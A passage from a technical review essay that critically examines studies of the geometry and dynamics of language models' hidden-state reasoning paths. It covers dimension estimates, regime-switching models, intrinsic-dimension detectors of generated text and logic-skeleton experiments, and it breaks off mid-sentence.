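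On programming problems, the reasoning models' paths needed more components to capture 90% of the variance when the problem was harder, with a median correlation of 0.65. TwoNN gave the opposite result, with a correlation of −0.41 between difficulty and estimated dimension. Harder problems also got longer answers, and length explained most of both correlations. After Gjølbye and colleagues subtracted the part that the logarithm of the length predicted, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.03.

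### Anderson's study of four kinds of reasoning

Anderson made the most ambitious claims about dimension. He recorded 25,000 chains of thought at the last layer of two models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The tasks were to assign US Supreme Court opinions to 14 issue areas, solve school math word problems, answer graduate-level science questions, and complete short programming functions from descriptions.

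| Domain | Problems | Components across problems, 8B → 70B | Components within one answer, 8B → 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 → 274 | 51 → about 280 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 → 501 | 51 → 51 |
| Science | 500 | 237 → 235 | 51 → about 228 |
| Programming | 164 | 115 → 92 | about 103 → 84 |

The third column is d₉₅. Anderson reports the fourth only as a ratio to the third, and dividing the two gives the numbers shown.

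He interprets the fall from 501 to 274 as "crystallization", in which a larger model reorganises legal reasoning into a compact, orderly form. He describes science and mathematics as staying "liquid" because their counts hardly change, and programming as forming a "lattice" because its states fall into clearer clusters in the larger model. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next. For programming, the best score rose from 0.13 to 0.42, and the best number of clusters rose from two to five.

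Anderson calculated the third column and the clusters from the start states h₀ alone, one per problem, which the model computes before it writes any of its answer. The counts therefore show how the model's representations of the questions differ, and they don't describe reasoning paths. The five clusters divide 164 programming questions into groups, which may not correspond to five strategies for solving them.

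Anderson found a local dimension of about 20 to 25 in nearly all conditions, and also for the start states, using the Levina-Bickel estimator with ten neighbours. He takes this as a stable low-dimensional core of reasoning. But if 5,000 points filled a ball in 25 dimensions, the tenth neighbour of a point at the centre would lie at 78% of the ball's radius. With so few points, the neighbourhoods cover most of the cloud, so the estimate reveals little about any fine structure.

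### Whether 501 is a ceiling

Text length can't explain the 501 components, since each problem contributes one state. Sample size can't either, because 5,000 and 7,473 states allow thousands of components. But sample size limits science to 499 components and programming to 163, so their low counts are partly due to their small datasets.

The value 501 appears suspiciously often: three times, in two domains and in two models whose states have 4,096 and 8,192 coordinates. The derived value 51 appears four times. A program that keeps at most 500 components for the pooled states and 50 for a single answer, and returns one more than the maximum when they don't reach 95%, would produce these values. Anderson mentions no such cap, so this is a guess, but three identical counts are hard to explain otherwise.

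If the guess is right, 501 means "more than 500", so the mathematics count could have doubled or halved between the two models without the results showing it. The fall in law would still be real, and larger than the reported 45%.

The cap would matter more for another main result. Anderson reports that the ratio of the two counts in law fell from 9.82 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger one, and describes this as the untangling of a folded surface. Most of that change comes from the count within one answer, which rises from 51 to about 280. If 51 was a cap, the smaller model's true count may also have been near 280. Anderson's discussion gives the smaller model's ratio as about 1.1, which contradicts the 9.82.

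Even if the fall in the count for law is real, a few large coordinates in the 70B model could cause it by holding much of the variance. The count uses raw hidden states, and models differ greatly in how much variance such coordinates hold. Repeating the calculation on standardised states would test this.

Anderson's other evidence for crystallization is alignment, the average cosine between each answer's displacement h_T − h₀ and the mean displacement. From the smaller model to the larger, alignment rose from 0.72 to 0.94 in law and stayed at about 0.95 in mathematics. He interprets high alignment as convergence on one reasoning route. But every path starts at the same formatting token at the end of the prompt, and every answer that finishes normally probably ends on the same end-of-answer token. The displacement between the hidden states at those two tokens is similar whatever the model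 writes between them. Answers that hit the 512-token limit end on an arbitrary word, which would lower the alignment. If the smaller model wrote more of these in law, that alone could explain its lower alignment there.

### Whether the path oscillates

In all eight conditions, the cosine between successive step vectors was between −0.40 and −0.42. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and feed-forward layers pull the state in opposite directions. But both kinds of layer run at every token, so their alternation within the stack doesn't explain a reversal between one token and the next.

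Anderson compares his value with 0, which he correctly gives as the value for a random walk, but not with −0.5, the value for independent points. The process described earlier, in which each state keeps a fifth of the previous one, gives −0.4 without any oscillation. This process would also explain why the domain and the model's size have little effect, since any states that mostly change from one word to the next would give a similar value.

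The cosine between steps two apart would distinguish the explanations. If the path swung back and forth, each step would point in roughly the same direction as the one two before it, so the cosine would be positive. The process without oscillation would give −0.08.

### Predicting the last state from the first

Anderson's most practical idea is that the last state of an orderly path might be predicted without computing the states in between. He trained networks to map the first state h₀ directly to the last state h_T, using 70% of the problems for training, 15% for choosing the best version and 15% for testing. The best network also received the first step, h₁ − h₀. On legal tasks, its predictions had a similarity of 74.7% to the real last states.

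Anderson trained a second small network, a decoder, to predict the first token after the answer marker from a predicted state. It was right 63.6% of the time, 10 percentage points above the baselines. The comparison he defines for this test is always choosing the most common token, which would therefore be right about 54% of the time. The target token comes from the model's own output, so the score measures agreement with the model, not whether the legal answers are correct.

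The result doesn't show that the network reproduces the reasoning. The network's only inputs are the first state and the first step, so it can't add information about the answer that these don't contain. A decoder trained directly on the same inputs might do just as well, and Anderson reports no such comparison. He also doesn't report the decoder's accuracy on real last states, which would show how much accuracy is lost by using predicted states instead.

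A stricter test uses the language model's own output layer instead of a trained decoder. According to Anderson, this checks whether the predicted state lies where the model could use it. He says the best network did better on this test than a rival design but gives no figure, so there is no evidence that a model could continue from a predicted state.

The experiment also doesn't test the claim that compact geometry makes reasoning easier to predict. The networks learned from the 8B model's legal chains, which Anderson classifies as high-dimensional and tangled. He left the 70B model, where he reports crystallization, to future work. A test would require training the same networks in several domains and comparing their gains.

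### Telling generated text from human text

Other researchers measure the dimension of a finished text without looking inside the model that wrote it. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) passed texts of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa, an encoder model, and treated the resulting vectors, one per token, as a cloud of points.

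They estimated the cloud's dimension from its minimal spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points. On a line, new points between the old ones add no length to the tree. In a plane, the length grows as √n, where n is the number of points, and in d dimensions it grows as n^((d−1)/d). The researchers drew random subsets of different sizes, fitted the slope κ of log length against log n, and calculated d = 1/(1 − κ). They call the result the persistent homology dimension.

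Human-written English text had a dimension of 9 to 10, and generated text had a dimension of about 8, whether it came from GPT-2, OPT or GPT-3.5. These dimensions correspond to slopes of about 0.895 and 0.875. The gap in dimension is not much larger than the standard deviation among human texts, which was 1.0 to 1.3. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, a detector based on this dimension caught 40% of GPT-3.5 texts, compared with 30% for the best existing tool. Rewriting the generated texts with a paraphrasing program did not help them evade detection. The detector's average AUROC across ten languages was 0.78.

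An estimated dimension of 9 from 300 points can't establish that a text lies on a nine-dimensional surface. It is far above the Eckmann-Ruelle limit of 5.0 for that many points. That limit applies to the correlation dimension, though, and the tree method had smaller errors on noisy test data than the other estimators Tulchinskii and colleagues tried. The estimate is more useful as a score for comparing texts of similar length. Random tokens score highest and one repeated token scores lowest, so the score seems to reflect how varied a text is.

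If so, a generator that writes more varied text should evade the detector. Tulchinskii and colleagues had already found that text sampled at high temperature has a higher dimension than human text. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) reports the same reversal for GPT-4o, whose texts had a higher dimension than human texts, while texts from an older GPT-3.5 model had a lower one. A threshold set on the older model would therefore classify GPT-4o's texts as human, which contradicts the original claim that the gap holds regardless of the generator.

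The intrinsic dimension of human text also varies. Tulchinskii and colleagues found about 7 for Chinese and Japanese, and *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024) found 6 to 7 for Hindi. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) cautions that estimates depend on the encoder, vary between runs because they use random subsets, and can't be compared directly across estimators.

Dimension estimates are known to be weak on short texts, and *Short-PHD* (2025) tries to fix this by inserting off-topic content before measuring. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024) uses the dimension to judge datasets of generated text. It computes the KL divergence between the distributions of dimension for human and generated texts in both directions, and scores the dataset by the difference. A low score is supposed to mean that the texts are nearly indistinguishable. But two bell curves of equal width have the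 same divergence in both directions, so they score zero however far apart they are.

### The correlation dimension of a model's predictions

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, used much longer texts: the first 20,000 tokens of the 60 longest articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. At each token they took the logarithms of all the next-token probabilities, a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. They then measured the correlation dimension of these vectors.

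For models that predicted the text well, the average dimension was consistently about 6.5, below the limit of 8.6 for a reliable estimate from 20,000 points. For Qwen2.5-32B, individual articles ranged from 3.3 to 8.3, and their dimension was unrelated to how predictable they were. A random walk has a dimension of 2, so the predictions don't drift like a random walk. Text with shuffled words gave estimates above 10, which is over the limit, so we can conclude only that its dimension is high. Exactly repeated patterns gave 1.8.

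The dimension reflects more than repeated words. Du and Tanaka-Ishii compared ten Japanese novels in normal script with the same novels in phonetic script, which has far fewer distinct characters. A count of repeated word pairs differed by 30% between the versions, but the dimension differed by only 6%. The dimension also depends on how much text the model is given. As the context grew, it rose from about 3 to a peak of 8 at 32 tokens, then fell to about 6.5.

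The slope is measured only where the number of close pairs lies between 10 and half the number of tokens. For 20,000 tokens, the number of pairs varies a thousandfold over this range, but at a dimension of 6.5 the distance varies less than threefold. The consistent value across models suggests a real regularity in how predictions recur in long texts, but such a narrow range of distances is weak evidence for a power law.

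The evidence from short texts is weaker. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had eight models continue lists of random names to a total of about 1,024 tokens. The dimension ranked the models in nearly the same order as a benchmark of long-form writing (rank correlation 0.95). But the two best models had values of 8.89, well above the limit of 6.0 for texts of that length, and these values were estimated from distances that differed by a factor of only about 1.6. As with the detectors, the number may be a useful score even if it isn't a dimension.

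They also used Falcon3-10B to compare normal answers to 20 general questions with deliberately bad ones. Normal answers averaged 5.0 dimensions, bland ones 4.5, incoherent ones 4.0 and repetitive ones 3.8. The encyclopedia articles averaged 6.6 with the same model, but the answers were shorter, which may account for part of the difference. A detector of poor text based on this measure would therefore need to compare answers of equal length.

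## A drift-and-noise model fitted to sentence-level paths

Dimension counts do not depend on the order of a path's states. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, modelled how the state moves from one sentence to the next. They collected about 9,800 chains of thought from eight models, including Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, on question sets ranging from school mathematics to common-sense reasoning (seven sets according to the abstract, eight in the list). They split each chain into sentences and kept the final-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence. This gave about 40,000 steps between sentences, or roughly four per chain.

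Carson and Reisizadeh chose sentences because they regard steps between tokens as mostly syntactic noise, and they report that sentence steps are orders of magnitude longer. This is hard to reconcile with the geometry, because a sentence step is the sum of the token steps inside it. In a 20-token sentence, it can be at most 20 times as long as the average token step, and only if the path is straight. If the path turns by more than 90° at every token, sentence and token steps should have similar lengths. Perhaps the two measurements used different scales. They also discarded all steps below a minimum length, so their model doesn't cover stretches where the state hardly moves.

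### Drift, noise and regimes

Their starting point is a stochastic differential equation, which describes movement that is partly systematic and partly random:

dh = μ_Z(h) dt + B_Z(h) dW.

Here h is the hidden state and t is time, counted in sentences. The drift μ gives the average direction and speed of movement from the current position. W is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, and B sets the strength of the noise in each direction. Z is the regime, a hidden label from 1 to K that selects the drift and noise. It switches at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current label.

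With only one state per sentence, Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a version that moves in steps, called a switching linear dynamical system:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + V(M_Z Vᵀhₜ + b_Z) + ε.

The 40 columns of V are the first 40 principal components, so Vᵀhₜ reduces the state to 40 coordinates. The matrix M_Z and the vector b_Z turn these coordinates into a predicted change, and V maps that change back to the full hidden-state space. The noise ε is Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on the regime. The table T gives the probability of moving from regime i to regime j at each sentence.

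In one dimension, with M = −0.3 and b = 0.6, the drift moves a state from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.02, covering 30% of the remaining distance to 2 at each sentence. With b = −0.6, the state approaches −2 instead. If the regime changes from b = 0.6 to b = −0.6 partway through, the path turns around and heads toward −2.

The 40 directions account for about half of the variance. Carson and Reisizadeh chose this number to keep the calculation manageable and do not claim that the path stays within 40 dimensions. The formula predicts no change in the remaining directions. As in Sarfati and colleagues' formula for the layers, the noise stands for whatever the formula misses, which here includes the words of the next sentence.

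### How they estimated the regimes

Carson and Reisizadeh first fitted a single linear rule, hₜ₊₁ ≈ Ahₜ + c, which explained 51% of the variance in the next state (R² = 0.51). The distribution of its errors had several peaks, which they took as a sign of several kinds of movement. They then fitted a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters to the errors and compared values of K using AIC and BIC, a similar score whose penalty for extra parameters grows with the amount of data. Both suggested K = 4. They describe the four regimes as a simple approximation of a more complex pattern.

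They then estimated the model with expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current parameters to compute the probability that each regime was active at each sentence. The second refits each regime's M, b and noise by regression, weighting each sentence by that regime's probability, and re-estimates T from the expected number of switches. The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

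Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the four regimes correspond to phases such as breaking down a problem, putting together an answer, exploring, and getting stuck in a failing loop. But the errors come from eight models whose hidden states differ in size and scale, and pooling them could produce separate peaks even if each model had only one kind of movement. The paper does not report how the clusters divide among models or question sets.

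They also compare the regimes to valleys in an energy landscape, where a particle stays in one valley until noise pushes it into another. Valleys make positions cluster, but the clusters here are in the errors of the predicted changes. A random walk with no valleys would also have two kinds of error if it alternated between long and short steps. Better evidence for valleys would be that states in each regime approach a stable point, like the 2 in the example. The fitted M and b would give these points directly, but Carson and Reisizadeh do not report them.

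### How well it predicts the next sentence

On held-out chains, the model explained 68% of the variance in the next state according to the text, and 74% according to the table that compares it with simpler versions:

| Version | R² |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 directions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all directions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 directions | 0.58 |
| One linear rule, all directions | 0.51 |
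| Four regimes, each with only a constant shift | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.58 and 0.74 is the fairest estimate of what the regimes add, because both versions use 40 directions. If these scores cover only the projected states, as they do in the tests on other models, an R² of 0.68 means the model explains about a third of the variance of the full hidden state.

Paths with no dynamics could give nearly the same R². Suppose each chain has its own fixed point, set by the question, and its sentence states scatter independently around it. If 70% of all variance lies between chains, the best linear prediction from the last sentence has an R² of 0.7² = 0.49, and predicting no change gives 0.40. These are close to the measured 0.51 and 0.35. Averaging four earlier sentences raises R² to 0.63, and the regime probabilities, which depend on earlier sentences, can carry some of the same information.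 The fixed point cancels out of turning angles, but it raises R². Shuffling the sentences within each chain would help to separate the two explanations, since it would leave the scattered process statistically unchanged.

The regimes may also seem to predict the next state better than they really do, because their probabilities may have been computed using that state. Carson and Reisizadeh's formula bases the probabilities on states up to the current one, but they say they used forward-backward inference, which normally uses later states too. If the next state were a single number drawn from a normal distribution, a label recording only whether it was above or below average would explain 64% of its variance. The effect would be smaller in 40 dimensions, but they don't say how they avoided it.

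They tested transfer by fitting the drift-and-noise model to one language model on one question set and applying it to others. When fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics, it had an R² of 0.73 on the same material, 0.65 for the same language model on multi-step yes-or-no questions, 0.48 for Mistral-7B on mathematics, and 0.28 for Phi-3-Medium on questions about everyday physical tasks. The 0.73 isn't a held-out result because, according to the appendix, they used all available chains for both fitting and testing.

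The transfer between models is hard to interpret. A hidden state has 8,192 coordinates in Llama-2-70B and 4,096 in Mistral-7B, so the 40 directions from one model can't be used in the other. If each model had its own 40 directions, the first direction in one would have no particular relation to the first in the other. Little might then carry over beyond the tendency of successive sentence states to resemble each other.

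### Reasoning that goes wrong

The evidence on failure comes from a case study separate from the main experiment, which doesn't show that any of the four regimes accompanies wrong answers. In the case study, Carson and Reisizadeh led Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT toward false beliefs on twelve themes, including vaccines and conspiracy theories, by inserting misleading prompts at fixed points in some chains. They compared these with chains that began from neutral questions. At each of about 50 sentences, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and calculated a belief score, P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

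The scores tended to stay near 0 or jump to near 1, so Carson and Reisizadeh used three regimes: factual, transitional and misinformed. Their model predicted with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma whether a chain would end in the false belief. A small recurrent network reached 68% and 65%, and a linear model 55% and 52%, though the paper's text gives higher figures for these baselines than its table does. Misleading prompts made a switch into the misinformed regime much more likely.

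None of the baselines uses the visible text. Knowing only which chains contained misleading prompts might predict the outcome just as well, but the study doesn't include that comparison. Carson and Reisizadeh present their simulations as reproducing the timing of the shifts, but they added a displacement, estimated from the misled chains, at chosen points in each simulated path. When they left it out, the rapid shifts disappeared. The fitted equation therefore describes how the state responds to an outside push, and the case study doesn't show that it can predict when a model will go wrong without one.

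Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, connected regimes to ordinary errors. They fitted the same kind of model to language models before and after reasoning training, and scored each regime by how often chains that passed through it ended in correct answers. They generated four partial answers per question, up to a quarter of the allowed length, and continued only the most promising one before adding some fresh attempts. This beat self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several attempts, in 11 of 12 comparisons. The average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. But the selection rule combined four scores, including a separate measure of reasoning quality, so the result doesn't show how much the regimes contributed.

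### Potentials and energies

Other researchers have borrowed more heavily from physics. In *Dynamic Manifold Evolution Theory*, Zhang and Dong (2025) propose that

dh/dt = −∇V(h) + g(h, u),

where V is a potential, a landscape in which the state rolls downhill, and g is a force from the context u. The valleys of V are attractors that stand for coherent meanings. Zhang and Dong identify −∇V with the feed-forward parts of a transformer and g with attention.

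The equation rules out very little, because for any landscape V, g can make up the difference between downhill motion and what the model really does. Zhang and Dong argue that a wide enough feed-forward network could approximate a downhill flow, but this doesn't show that trained networks do. They also mix layer-axis and token-axis paths, treating layers as time in their theory but measuring movement across tokens. In the revised version, they describe the potential and the attractors as phenomenological constructs, meaning descriptions of observed behaviour and not mechanisms inside the network.

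Zhang and Dong offer clustering as evidence for attractors. They reduced each path to two or three principal components, grouped the points with a clustering algorithm, and computed the silhouette score. The first version of the paper used 400 continuations of the single prompt "The future of AI is". The revised version covers 1,080 runs and reports an average score of 0.517, with a standard deviation of 0.149.

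A random walk has no attractors but gives about the same silhouette score. PCA turns a long random walk into a smooth arc, and cutting the arc in half gives a score of about 0.57 in two dimensions. The revised version includes a comparison with time-shuffled paths, but the silhouette score doesn't depend on the order of the points, so shuffling can't test whether the clusters are attractors.

The link to text quality is also weak. Zhang and Dong call the average step length "state continuity" and treat high values as smooth, although long steps mean a jumpy path. In the first version's regressions, longer steps went with text that was easier for GPT-2 XL to predict, which contradicts their claim that smoother paths give more fluent text. In the revised version, they say the effect of step length disappears after shuffling, but their table still shows a significant effect.

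*Geometric Analysis of Reasoning Trajectories* (Marín, 2024) defines the energy of a reasoning step as H = T − V, where T is half the squared length of the step to the next fact and V is minus the cosine similarity between the current fact and the question. The idea comes from Hamiltonian mechanics, where energy is T + V, determines how a system moves, and stays constant if the system is isolated. Marín's formula has the opposite sign on V and doesn't determine the next step, so it scores a chain without explaining its movement.

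Marín used BERT to convert chains of science facts for multiple-choice questions into vectors, so the paths contain no hidden states from a model that was generating text. The reported energies are also impossible under the stated formula. T can't be negative and a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so H can't fall below −1, yet most reported values of H are between −9.5 and −9.0.

The energies of valid and invalid chains overlap heavily. Marín's classifier labels 78% of chains correctly, but only 18% of the chains it calls valid are valid. The reported error rates imply that about one chain in ten is valid, so labeling every chain invalid would be about 90% accurate. A second classifier, based on the chains' principal components, reached 90.5%, no real improvement on that baseline. Marín describes the connection to physics as largely metaphorical, and *Discrete Semantic States and Hamiltonian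 Dynamics in LLM Embedding Spaces* (Laine, 2026) adds a similar caution to a later Hamiltonian account.

### Whether regimes are states of the model

Carson and Reisizadeh's regimes have more support than these energies because they improve a measurable prediction. But the improvement doesn't mean that the language model has four modes, since four linear rules will also fit a single curved relationship better than one linear rule does. One way to tell would be to compare the regimes with a single flexible, nonlinear rule. The recurrent network in the case study is such a rule and did worse than the regimes, but the comparison wasn't fair if the regime probabilities drew on later states.

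Harrasse and colleagues tested regimes on sentence-end states from one layer, compressed with CEBRA, an encoder trained to place neighbouring sentences close together. On two mathematics sets, regimes improved R² over a single linear rule by only 0.035 to 0.116. In all six comparisons, the gain was smaller in the model trained for reasoning than in its base model. Regimes usually lasted longer in the reasoning models, but this didn't make the next state easier to predict.

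When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences in each chain, the gain became negative, at −0.05 to −0.44. The regimes therefore depend on sentence order, which rules out a purely static clustering. But a gradual change of topic would also depend on order, and a regime model would cut that change into pieces. Predictions also got worse when they swapped regime labels at random, but this would happen with any labels fitted to the data, including arbitrary cuts through a continuous change.

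The number of regimes isn't stable either. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B, the effective number, which gives less weight to rarely used regimes, was 3.0 on difficult mathematics problems and 7.4 on simple arithmetic ones. Harrasse and colleagues prove that any regime can be split into identical copies, with suitable switching probabilities, without changing the probability of any path, so data can't distinguish the two models. A researcher who chooses too many regimes therefore can't tell from the fit how long the real ones last. BIC favours the smaller model only because it penalises extra parameters.

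Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by its role in the reasoning, and sentences with different roles mostly fell into different regimes. This makes the regimes easier to interpret, but it also means someone might be able to assign them just by reading the chain. To test this, one could check whether the hidden states improve predictions when a model already has the sentence labels.

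Even a perfect set of regimes could not capture the true dynamics, because a transformer's full state is its visible context. Suppose two chains have the same 40 coordinates and the same regime, but one contains "48 / 2 = 24" and the other "48 / 2 = 26". Their next sentences will probably use different numbers, and the switching model has to treat that difference as noise. The proof that a last hidden state almost always identifies its whole context doesn't apply to the 40 coordinates, because the projection discards half the variance. EAGLE's draft models need the chosen token to predict a state one token ahead, whereas this model has to predict a whole sentence ahead without any tokens.

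Harrasse and colleagues tested whether the next regime depends only on the current one. They compared the frequencies of two-sentence switches with those implied by the one-sentence probabilities, and the match was closer than for shuffled labels, especially in reasoning models. This result applies to the labels, not the hidden states. A direct test would add a representation of the text so far to the drift-and-noise model's inputs. If this improved the prediction of the next hidden state, the 40 coordinates and the regime would not be the full state. Harrasse and colleagues describe their own switching model as an approximation and do not claim that it generates the hidden states.

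## One argument written in many topics and languages

The topic, sentence forms and logical position all change together as a chain of thought proceeds, so a pattern in its path could come from any of them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the logic in *The Geometry of Reasoning* by having the same arguments written about many topics in several languages. They conclude that logic governs the path's "velocity", meaning the step vectors from one sentence to the next.

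### Thirty skeletons, twenty topics, four languages

GPT-5 wrote the texts in two stages. It first produced 30 abstract arguments in logical symbols, each with 8 to 16 numbered steps. It then rewrote each argument for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, keeping the number and order of the steps. This accounts for 2,400 of the dataset's 2,430 texts, and the other 30 are presumably the symbolic versions.

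One nine-step skeleton, for example, starts with the rule "if A then B". In the weather version, A is moisture converging over a city and B is thunderclouds developing. In the finance version, A is a firm earning more than three times its interest costs and B is its ability to pay that interest. Both texts later state A as a fact and conclude B "from [1] and [5]".

Zhou and colleagues ran the texts through six models, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Llama 3 with 8 billion. They averaged the last-layer hidden states over the tokens of each step, so each text became a path of 8 to 16 points. They compared pairs of paths step by step in three ways. Position similarity is the average cosine between the states, step-vector similarity is the average cosine between the step vectors, and curvature similarity is the correlation between the two paths' curvature values.

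Their measure of curvature is Menger curvature. Any three points that don't lie on a line determine exactly one circle, and the Menger curvature is 1 divided by that circle's radius. For three successive states it equals

2 sin θ / |hₜ₊₁ − hₜ₋₁|,

where θ is the turning angle. A gentle bend fits on a large circle and has low curvature. If both steps have length s, the formula becomes 2 sin(θ/2)/s, which is 1.41/s for the 90° turns of a random walk and 1.73/s for independent points. Unlike the formula that Jiang and colleagues use, it distinguishes a turn of 60° from one of 120°. It also depends on the length of the steps, which Zhou and colleagues see as an advantage over the plain angle.

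### What the similarities measure

The results for Qwen3 0.6B are below. The number after each arrow comes from a control in which Zhou and colleagues shuffled each text's sentences before the model read them.

| Pairs of texts with the same | Position | Step vectors | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical skeleton | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.53 → 0.02 |
| Topic | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.11 → 0.03 |
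| Language | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.13 → 0.04 |

Position similarity depends mostly on language. Each text shares its skeleton with 79 others, of which 19 are in the same language. If those 19 pairs have the usual same-language similarity of 0.85, they contribute 0.20 of the average similarity of 0.26, and the other 60 pairs average about 0.07. The same calculation for texts on one topic gives an average of about 0.12 for pairs in different languages. So topic matters much less than language, although Zhou and colleagues group the two as the surface features that dominate position.

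Subtracting each state from the next removes whatever stays constant throughout a text. The language never changes within a text and the topic hardly does, so the subtraction causes most of the fall from 0.85 to 0.08. The fall would happen even if the models represented no logic.

The informative comparison is between a cosine of 0.17 for texts with the same skeleton and 0.07 or 0.08 for texts that mostly have different ones. If each step vector is the sum of a part shared by all texts with the same skeleton and an unrelated remainder, a cosine of 0.17 means that the shared part makes up 17% of the squared length. Almost half of that also appears between texts with different skeletons, so roughly a tenth of the squared length is specific to the skeleton. This is well above chance, but it is a small share for something supposed to govern the path.

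Same-skeleton pairs may also be more similar within a language than across languages, which the average would not show. If their step-vector similarity were 0.40 within a language and 0.10 across languages, the average would still be 0.17. Heat maps for five of the skeletons suggest that some of the similarity holds across languages, but the paper doesn't report the similarity for pairs that differ in both topic and language, which would be the cleanest test of the claim.

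### Sentence forms and sentence lengths

Texts with the same skeleton share sentence forms as well as logic. Every version of the nine-step example has three if-then rules, then two plain facts, then four conclusions that cite earlier steps by number. A model that distinguished only "if" sentences from "from [1] and [5]" sentences would produce similar step vectors for all 80 versions, without representing whether any conclusion follows.

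The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling scrambles the order of sentence forms along with the logic. The other rows of the table suggest that the order of forms matters. Shuffling reduced step-vector similarity from 0.07 to 0.02 for pairs of same-topic texts and from 0.08 to 0.04 for pairs of same-language texts, although only about 3% of those pairs share a skeleton. These texts probably share an order in which rules come first and conclusions last.

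Sentence length could also explain the curvature results. In many dimensions, random paths turn by nearly the same angle at every point, so differences in Menger curvature come mainly from the lengths of the steps, with shorter steps giving higher curvature. Averages over more tokens are less noisy, so they lie closer together. If the tokens' states varied independently, doubling the length of three successive sentences would raise the Menger curvature by 41%. Two texts with long and short sentences in the same places would then have correlated curvature.

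The nine-step example shows how strong this effect could be. If each bracketed number counts as a word, the sentence lengths of its English weather and English finance versions correlate at 0.57. The correlation is 0.77 between the German weather and English finance versions, which differ in both topic and language. For comparison, the curvature similarity for texts with a shared skeleton is 0.53. One example can't establish the cause, but it shows that the visible text alone could plausibly produce a similarity of this size.

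It would also explain why the results barely change between the six models, since all of them read the same sentences, with the same lengths and connectives. The curvature similarity for a shared skeleton was between 0.46 and 0.58 across the models, and the step-vector similarity was between 0.15 and 0.19. Zhou and colleagues see this stability as a sign of a possibly universal law of how models internalize logic.

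Two controls would help. The first would apply the same shuffle to every version of a skeleton, which would keep the sentence forms aligned while putting conclusions before their premises. The single-digit similarities after shuffling suggest that each text was shuffled differently instead. The second, better control would use invalid arguments. For example, a text could keep the rule that converging moisture produces thunderclouds, state that thunderclouds have developed, and conclude that moisture is converging. The words and sentence forms would stay almost the same, but the conclusion would no longer follow. If logic controls the step vectors, the paths of valid and invalid versions should differ systematically.

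### Reading an argument and making one

The paper's theory doesn't settle the question. Zhou and colleagues assume that the states are samples from a smooth curve, and they prove that the change between two steps is the integral of the velocity along that curve. Both the assumption and the result would hold for random points too, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. The researchers acknowledge that no experiment could rigorously verify the smoothness. They show, as supporting evidence, that step lengths vary without sudden jumps in six answers to one mathematics problem.

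The models in the main experiment also only read arguments that GPT-5 had written and didn't reason themselves. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, restricting their claims to language understanding and declining to relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's output. Yet they present the results as a challenge to the "stochastic parrots" argument, which holds that models trained to predict text can't acquire meaning from it. The experiment can't support that challenge until it separates logical structure from sentence form.

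Later papers have mostly adopted the framework or criticised its scope. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) uses curvature similarity to compare four models on arguments of 6 to 11 steps. It ranks BERT first and Qwen last, and attributes BERT's lead to its ability to read text in both directions. The ranking is based on the assumption that curvature similarity reflects logic, so it isn't independent evidence for that assumption. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) calls the analysis by Zhou and colleagues largely theoretical and focused on idealised logical structures rather than the noisy text that models usually handle.

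*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model reason through BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, with many different sets of misleading names for the puzzle's actions and properties. The study averages the representation of each action over all namings and measures how closely the representation under one naming matches that average. The match improved substantially as the model reasoned and levelled off around 7,000 tokens. Representations of different actions moved apart, so the improvement isn't just a general increase in similarity. However, the study took the averages at 7,000 tokens, which could partly explain why the match stops improving there.

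### Progress and stability in a model's own reasoning

Jiang and colleagues cite the idea of logic as a velocity when they analyse chains of thought written by models. Their theory is a drift-and-noise equation like Carson and Reisizadeh's. The drift dominates in correct reasoning, so the path moves steadily onward, but it vanishes in wrong reasoning and the path becomes a random walk. Any steady movement would give the same result, so the equation doesn't establish that the drift is logic.

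Their method, TRACED, reduces each chain to two numbers:

1. It applies the vocabulary-score weighting described earlier to the last-layer hidden states. Jiang and colleagues call this whitening, although it doesn't equalise the variances.
2. It computes the covariance of the step vectors separately for labelled correct and incorrect chains. From the matrix for correct chains it subtracts the other, rescaled to the same overall size, and keeps the eight directions with the largest positive difference.
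3. In these eight dimensions it measures progress, the end-to-end distance per token, and stability, the average curvature.
4. It fits a two-dimensional bell curve to the scores of the correct chains and another to those of the incorrect ones. A new chain gets the label of the curve under which its scores are more likely.

Jiang and colleagues choose directions in which correct chains take relatively large steps, so it is not surprising that these chains also travel farther in those directions. The directions do carry over to questions that they didn't use for calibration. But the finding that correct reasoning makes more progress doesn't come from the geometry alone, because they used chains already known to be correct to choose the directions.

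They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on six question sets, covering mathematics, science, social situations and the morals of fables. The AUROC of TRACED ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, and it scored highest in 21 of the 24 combinations. These are the averages over all 24:

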